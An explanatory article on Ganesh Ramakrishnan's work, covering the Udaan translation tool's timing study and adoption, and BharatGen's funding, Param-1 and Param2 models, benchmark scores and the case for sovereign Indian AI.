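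| Document | Words | From scratch | Machine draft only | Udaan | Scratch ÷ Udaan | Draft ÷ Udaan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1,169 | 78.3 (25.7) | 70.3 (51.3) | 27.7 (15.0) | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Technical | 1,339 | 94.7 (77.4) | 52.3 (62.9) | 27.0 (5.2) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Literature | 747 | 88.3 (52.6) | 68.3 (66.4) | 29.0 (9.6) | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Udaan cut the time to about a third, whereas Ramakrishnan had announced a cut to one-sixth at the launch. At that speed, the technical document would have taken about 16 minutes instead of 27. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because he was talking about whole books and teams of experts. Book-wide replacement could save much more time in a 300-page book than in a three-page document. But a book also needs verifying and proofreading, which the study didn't time.

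With six people, the averages are also imprecise. Even if all six corrected the technical machine draft, the standard error of that average is about 26 minutes (62.9 / √6), as large as the 25-minute gap between it and Udaan's. It's therefore hard to say how much Udaan's editing features add to a machine draft. The saving over typing from scratch is better supported, most clearly for the finance document. Maheshwari and colleagues also didn't report who translated which document by which method, and anyone who had already translated a text would be faster the second time.

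The study measured time but did not independently score quality. The team observed that different people's translations were similar in meaning, but similar translations can share mistakes, particularly if they start from the same draft. With Udaan, people worked through the technical document at about 50 words a minute, which is quick for reading a text in two languages and correcting one of them, so a blind comparison by outside reviewers would have been valuable.

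### Books and users

The biggest early user was the All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE), the regulator of engineering colleges, which runs its own textbook scheme. In December 2022 it published *Acknowledgement to UDAAN TEAM, IIT Bombay for Technical Book Writing Scheme*, which credits the team with having "helped immensely" to speed up translation but doesn't give a number of books. Parthiban (2022), in *AICTE recognises IIT Bombay’s UDAAN project for translation of technical books*, mentions 218 first-year engineering books, but AICTE had announced that total in September 2021, the month Udaan launched, so it is weak evidence of Udaan's share. In a 2025 answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the government said that AICTE and the University Grants Commission had translated books with another app, Anuvadini.

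The figures for Udaan's own output come from the project's members, and they differ. In *Data Efficient Machine Learning for Educational Content Creation*, a summary of their 2023 tutorial, Ramakrishnan and Maheshwari wrote of "100s" of diploma and engineering books, each in more than 11 languages. They also said they would share lessons from a "sample" of 50 books across 11 languages. *Invited Tutorial at EDM 2023*, Maheshwari's web page about the event, lists a total of more than 100 books. Elsewhere on his site, he writes of more than 50 books in 10 languages and more than 100 professional translators using the tool.

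The safest figure is more than 50 books, about a tenth of the 500 the team hoped to translate into Hindi in the first year. The true total could be in the hundreds, but none of these counts gives the number of books finished in Hindi by September 2022. The project came much closer to its target of 15 languages, with 10 or 11. The Tribune reported at the launch that the plan depended on getting enough money, so the shortfall may have more to do with donations than with the software.

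Other public bodies signed up later. Maharashtra's higher education department decided to use Udaan for textbooks in Marathi, the state's main language. Under that voluntary plan, universities would have to assemble their own teams of translators and IIT Bombay would train them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Mumbai*. CSTT, whose dictionaries the project had relied on from the start, signed a formal agreement to exchange resources and expertise, which IIT Bombay announced in *IIT Bombay and CSTT Sign MoU for Project Udaan*.

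In May 2025, the Indira Gandhi National Open University (IGNOU), a distance-learning university, launched the platform with IIT Bombay (Shukla, 2025, *IGNOU, IIT Bombay launch AI translation platform to enable multilingual access*). The launch could matter more than another batch of translated textbooks, because IGNOU's students depend on its written course material. IIT Bombay's announcement (2025) describes the partnership's aims but gives no figures for translated courses.

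### Awards and companies

The Udaan paper won the best paper award at CODS-COMAD 2023, a data science conference in Mumbai. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the President of India released the first batch of engineering books translated with the tool. In November 2024, Maheshwari announced that he had won IIT Bombay's Impactful Research Award for 2023 for his PhD work as a whole, which included Udaan and research on labelling data.

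Analytics India Magazine has reported on two companies that came out of Udaan. In *How BharatGPT Will Mark India on the Global AI Map*, Ramakrishnan said the project had led to Bharat Bhasha Tech, a company "incubated at IIT Bombay". The magazine's profile of him names him as a co-founder of bbsAI and describes that company as the result of Udaan and the DECILE tools. The two may be the same business under different names, since they have the same origin and "bb" fits "Bharat Bhasha", but this is a guess because neither article mentions both.

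It's also unclear what rights Bharat Bhasha Tech has to the technology. Ramakrishnan spoke of incubation but didn't mention a licence. Chanakya University mentions start-ups that he has co-founded, transferred technology to or mentored, but doesn't name them. Any company can use Udaan's published code commercially because the team released it under the MIT licence, but it might need separate permission for any models or dictionaries that the licence doesn't cover.

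## How did he come to lead BharatGen, and what has it produced?

Before BharatGen, Ramakrishnan led a similar project, the BharatGPT consortium. In Analytics Insight's *BharatGPT*, a business partner, probably Vishnu Vardhan, says the project began in May 2022, when he met Ramakrishnan at MIT and they discussed building large language models for India. Vardhan founded the company Seetha Mahalaxmi Healthcare (SML). Analytics India Magazine reported that he and Ramakrishnan presented BharatGPT to NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, on 30 November, apparently in 2023. The consortium's eight academic members were the IITs in Bombay, Kanpur, Mandi, Hyderabad, Indore and Madras, IIIT Hyderabad and the management school IIM Indore.

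SML and the consortium worked together on a model called Hanooman, which they previewed in Mumbai in February 2024 with a video of a motorcycle mechanic asking it questions. Mint's *RIL-backed AI service in Mar* (2024) reported that the group included an arm of Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, and that Hanooman would launch in March in 11 languages. BNN Bloomberg (2024) also named the Indian government as a backer. According to Deccan Herald's *Ambani-backed AI model Hanooman to launch this March*, Ramakrishnan called Hanooman "a different genre of LLMs" and said speech-to-text would make it much easier to use.

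All of the eight institutions except IIT Indore were in BharatGen when it launched. SML and Reliance were not listed as members, and BharatGen describes its text models as trained from scratch. BharatGen seems to have inherited BharatGPT's academic network and leader, but not Hanooman.

### From government programme to company

India's Department of Science and Technology (DST) launched BharatGen in September 2024. DST's *Launch of BharatGen* names IIT Bombay as the lead and describes Ramakrishnan as leading the consortium's faculty. The plan was to finish in two years, with milestones up to July 2026. IIT Kharagpur and IIIT Delhi joined later, bringing the consortium to nine institutions.

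The consortium then set up the BharatGen Technology Foundation as a "Section 8" company, the Indian legal form for a not-for-profit. IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative* describes it as the institute's first AI company. Ramakrishnan said that a dedicated company gives the team "freedom and agility", according to Free Press Journal's *What Is BharatGen?*. Free Press Journal's *IIT Bombay Takes Homegrown AI BharatGen To The World Stage* reports that by June 2026 the company had more than 60 staff and planned to earn money by licensing models to businesses.

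Ramakrishnan's titles have included principal investigator (the person who answers to the funder for a research project), professor-in-charge and founding director. Rishi Bal was executive vice-president in September 2025 and chief executive by February 2026. The titles suggest that Ramakrishnan directs the research and the consortium while Bal runs the organisation. Bal is also the one who usually talks to the press about products and computing. But the division can't be very sharp, because both men are named as authors on the paper about BharatGen's first text model, and IIT Bombay's director has credited them jointly with leading the team.

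In November 2026 BharatGen added an advisory board of eight people, including the head of the National Stock Exchange, a Google engineering director and two retired deputy chiefs of the armed forces. The board has no stated power to approve or block decisions, and Kanchwala reported that the company hadn't said how often the board would meet or whether members would be paid. The company also hadn't said whether it was working on defence, but national security was already among the needs on its roadmap when IBM (2025), Ramakrishnan's former employer, announced a partnership with BharatGen.

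### The money

DST gave 235 crore rupees through a technology hub at IIT Bombay. The much larger sum comes from the IndiaAI Mission, the programme of the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), and sources disagree about it:

- **988.6 crore**, in a September 2025 press release, The Tribune's *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission*
- **1,058 crore**, in the Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen" as India's first sovereign multilingual and multimodal*
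- **900 crore**, in Free Press Journal's *India Bets Big On Public Digital Infrastructure Model For AI With BharatGen* (2026)

The last figure looks rounded. The first two differ by 69.4 crore, or 7%. DST's own grant of 235 crore can't explain the gap, because adding it to 988.6 crore would give about 1,224 crore. MeitY may have raised the award after September, or DST may have counted something that MeitY left out. For the original award, 988.6 crore is the better figure, since MeitY's most senior official gave it and said it covered one year.

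Most of the award pays for computing. Staff, data and overheads take less than a quarter, according to Agarwal (2025) in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*. *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* reports that about $100 million of the $112 million award is the value of a year's use of 13,642 Nvidia GPUs, the chips used for training AI models.

### Param-1

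Param-1, BharatGen's first text model, came out in 2025. It has 2.9 billion parameters and works in Hindi and English. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) has 22 authors, including Ramakrishnan, who is listed last, and his former doctoral student Rohit Saluja.

The team trained the model in three phases. After the first, it sometimes recalled facts poorly, so the second used more encyclopedias, textbooks and manuals. The third added long documents.

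| Phase | All tokens (trillions) | Hindi tokens (trillions) | Hindi share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General text | 5.0 | 1.52 | 30.4% |
| 2. Factual text | 2.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3. Long documents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Total | 7.5 | 2.77 | 36.9% |

The abstract gives the Indian-language share as 25%, which is too low even for the first phase. DST's figure of "over one-third" fits the totals. The totals count some text more than once, because a fifth of the text in the second and third phases came from earlier phases.

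BharatGen's Hindi text included translations from Ramakrishnan's earlier project, Udaan, as well as scanned books and cleaned web pages. Udaan's books can only have been a tiny part of it. Even 1,000 Hindi books of 100,000 words each would come to about 200 million tokens, or 0.013% of the Hindi text in the first phase.

Udaan may have mattered more in the second phase, where 30% of the tokens, or 600 billion, came from English sentences paired with their Hindi translations. Such pairs can help a model connect a fact from English text with its Hindi wording. Pundalik and colleagues named Udaan and a public collection, Samanantar, as examples of sources. The public collection used to train Udaan's translator had 8.46 million pairs, or only about 0.4 billion tokens at 50 tokens a pair. BharatGen must have used far more paired text from other sources or repeated what it had many times.

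#### The tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model processes. If it was designed mainly for English, it may split a Hindi or Odia word into many tokens, so the same text takes more computation and less of it fits into the model at once. This splitting is usually measured by fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

BharatGen built its own tokenizer and adjusted the mix of languages in the training text in rounds. Languages with high fertility, the average number of tokens per word, got more of the text in the next round. Suppose Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam start with a third of the text each and have fertilities of 1.5, 2 and 3. The ideal is 1, so their excesses are 0.5, 1 and 2. Dividing the text in proportion to these excesses would give target shares of 14%, 29% and 57%. Moving halfway to those targets gives new shares of about 24%, 31% and 45%.

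The finished tokenizer needs 1.43 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 1.77 and 1.97 for two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron tokenizer. For Odia, it needs 1.75 tokens per word, compared with more than 17 for Nemotron. However, Pundalik and colleagues trained Param-1 with the Nemotron tokenizer, even though they presented "tokenization fairness" as one of the model's three principles.

#### How good is it?

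The team compared Param-1 with five open models of two to three billion parameters. One of them, Sarvam-1, is from the Indian company Sarvam AI. These are percentages of correct answers from the paper's tables:

| Test | Param-1 | Sarvam-1 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Granite 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects, English (MMLU) | 46.0 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 66.0 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Academic subjects, Hindi (MMLU) | 36.1 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 30.6 |
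| Indian exams, Hindi (MILU) | 30.2 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 26.1 |
| Indian exams, English (MILU) | 36.3 | 32.1 | 37.6 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
| Indian culture (SANSKRITI) | 60.2 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 61.0 |
| Everyday physical sense (PIQA) | 79.3 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 78.2 |

Param-1 ranks first on everyday physical reasoning and last on academic subjects in English. On Indian culture it beats Sarvam-1, but Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 score almost ten points higher than Param-1. In Hindi, none of the six models scores far above 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would score because each question has four options.

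The paper's tables don't support its claim of "state-of-the-art performance" on India-specific tasks. Param-1 scores 48.3% on the Hindi exams in the text but 30.2% in the table. The text also has it beating both Qwen and Sarvam-1 on a science test where the table puts it behind them. On the Hindi version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the table gives Param-1 71.4% and 73.4%, while no other model reaches 44%. Those scores are identical to its scores on the English version, so they are probably a copying mistake.

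Param-1's best result is for writing in Hindi. Another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, graded the models on grammar, meaning and how well the output fitted the prompt. Param-1 averaged 3.88 and Sarvam-1, the next best, averaged 3.06. The exam scores suggest that Param-1 is better at writing Hindi than at answering knowledge questions in it.

### Param2 and the other models

BharatGen launched Param2 on 16 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. It covers English and 22 Indian languages and adds code, mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. The team trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as it used for Param-1.

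Param2 has 17 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of 64 specialised sub-networks, and it uses only a few of these for each token. It therefore needs about as much computation as a much smaller model, although a computer still has to hold all 17 billion parameters in memory. It can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 words of Hindi. That is short for a model released in 2026, although BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) calls it "long-context".

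Between the two, BharatGen released a version of Param-1 with more mathematics and code, a 16-language version, and versions for farming and finance. It has also built the speech recogniser Shrutam and the speech synthesiser Sooktam, and the second version of each covers 12 languages. Another of its models, Patram, has seven billion parameters and reads Indian documents.

Param2's licence lets anyone download and adapt the model but not use it commercially, though officials and executives describe these models as a public good. The restriction fits the plan to sell licences, but a start-up hoping to build on publicly funded AI would first have to make a deal with BharatGen.

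### Missing scores and the question of size

There is little independent evidence on Param2. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects published scores for the 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission supports. Agarwal and Jain, who both work at India's national identity authority, ran no tests themselves. They found that only Sarvam AI had published results across many kinds of task, while BharatGen's results were limited and mostly about Indian languages. For example, Param2 had no published score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test on which Sarvam's largest model got 78.7% and the best model in the survey got 94.1%.

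Agarwal and Jain stressed that a missing score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, since the developer may not have run the test or may have kept the result private. They classed Param2 as fully indigenous only provisionally because they hadn't verified how BharatGen trained it. They suggested requiring publicly funded developers to publish a minimum set of scores, which seems reasonable for the mission's largest beneficiary.

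BharatGen generally responds to comparisons with bigger models by saying that usefulness and cost matter more. Bal told Kanchwala, in *'No Single Tariff Can Hit Us'*, that India needs to build "the most useful models", not the biggest, and gave the example of a rural hospital running its own model. In *'Most real-world use cases don’t need trillion-parameter AI'* (Padmanabhan, 2026), he argued that most businesses and government offices need expertise in their own field. This is a fair defence of a 17-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't explain the missing scores, because a small model's usefulness can be measured too.

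It also seems hard to reconcile with the grant, which MeitY awarded for models of around a trillion parameters. Ramakrishnan said in 2025 that BharatGen would go "from a few million to certainly a trillion", according to Business Standard's *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*. The two positions are compatible if BharatGen trains a very large model and then distils it, which means using its outputs to train smaller, cheaper ones. That was Ramakrishnan's plan, and in Convergence Now's *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models* he described the goal as reliability and practical use.

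In February 2026 Bal promised "progressively larger models" during the year, but in November Param2 was still the largest that Kanchwala listed. The computing award would allow for much more. Bal said BharatGen had used roughly 4,000 GPUs for over a month. Thirty days of that use comes to 2.9 million GPU-hours, about 2.4% of the 119.5 million that 13,642 GPUs would provide in a year. Bal had earlier acknowledged delays in GPU supply, so the team may not have received all 13,642 on time.

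### Ramakrishnan's case for Indian models

Ramakrishnan gave his fullest public account of the technical problem in an interview with The Federal, *IIT professor highlights BharatGen's challenges in building LLMs for 16 Indian languages*. He said the main difficulty is that Indian languages have far less text than English. BharatGen gathers more by scanning copyright-free books, cleaning up public web data and using Udaan's translations. It also asks government departments for data, which he said was "trickling in", and IIM Indore has approached small local libraries, many of which are happy to share.

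He also thinks that if a model learns from all the Indian languages together, what it picks up from one with plenty of text should carry over to one with little, because the languages have much in common. Tamil and Malayalam share many words, for example, and Hindi, Marathi and Tamil all put the verb last, where English puts it in the middle. Many speech sounds overlap as well. He said that this overlap complements data but doesn't replace it, that BharatGen hasn't fully exploited it, and that there is "a long way to go". The team had begun work on speech for Bodo, a language of the north-east, but had little text.

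At the launch, DST claimed that BharatGen is data-efficient, which matches Ramakrishnan's academic speciality. The claim seems hard to reconcile with using 7.5 trillion tokens to train a model as small as Param-1. Gemma 2 has fewer parameters and Google trained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly English, yet it did better than Param-1 on academic subjects in English and on Indian culture. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google also used a larger model's outputs to train Gemma 2, which helped it learn more from each token.

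DST was talking particularly about languages with little digital text. Hindi has more than any other Indian language, so Param-1 hardly tests the idea. Good scores from Param2 in languages such as Bodo or Maithili would be better evidence, ideally compared with scores from models trained on each language alone. The IndicParam benchmark covers 11 languages with little text and includes Param2, but Agarwal and Jain cautioned that it isn't independent, because people from BharatGen helped write it.

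His other argument is that India needs control over its AI. In 2025 he told the business press that BharatGen rests on sovereignty, "Indianness" and accessibility. He meant that India should keep access to its own models, and that they should reflect its languages and culture and serve people such as farmers and gig workers. He emphasized speech because many Indians can't read well. In 2026, after a government order made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its advanced models, he told Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, that India must control "the data, the architecture, the training process, and the values embedded in post-training".

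Param-1 falls short of that standard in places. Most of its English text came from collections made abroad, such as FineWeb-Edu and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. For post-training, which teaches a model how to answer people, the team used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to write many of the example answers. It then used another Chinese model, from the Qwen family, to grade the examples and kept only those with perfect marks. Foreign models therefore influenced what counted as a good answer, which is close to what Ramakrishnan meant by values. But BharatGen chose the source texts and wrote the grading criteria, and it may have used a different process for Param2.

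At BharatGen's launch, Jitendra Singh, the science minister, called it the world's first government-funded project of its kind and said that it positions India as a global leader in generative AI. Ramakrishnan's statements are mostly more modest.

He has said little in public about AI safety. His closest remark, the one about values in post-training, concerns who sets a model's values more than how to make it safe. IIT Bombay says his projects address ethics and "responsible oversight" but gives no details. According to the Param-1 paper, the team removed personal details from the training text, filtered offensive, casteist and politically or religiously sensitive material out of the example answers, and tested the model for hateful output about minority groups. The team reported that Param-1 was no more toxic than comparable models.
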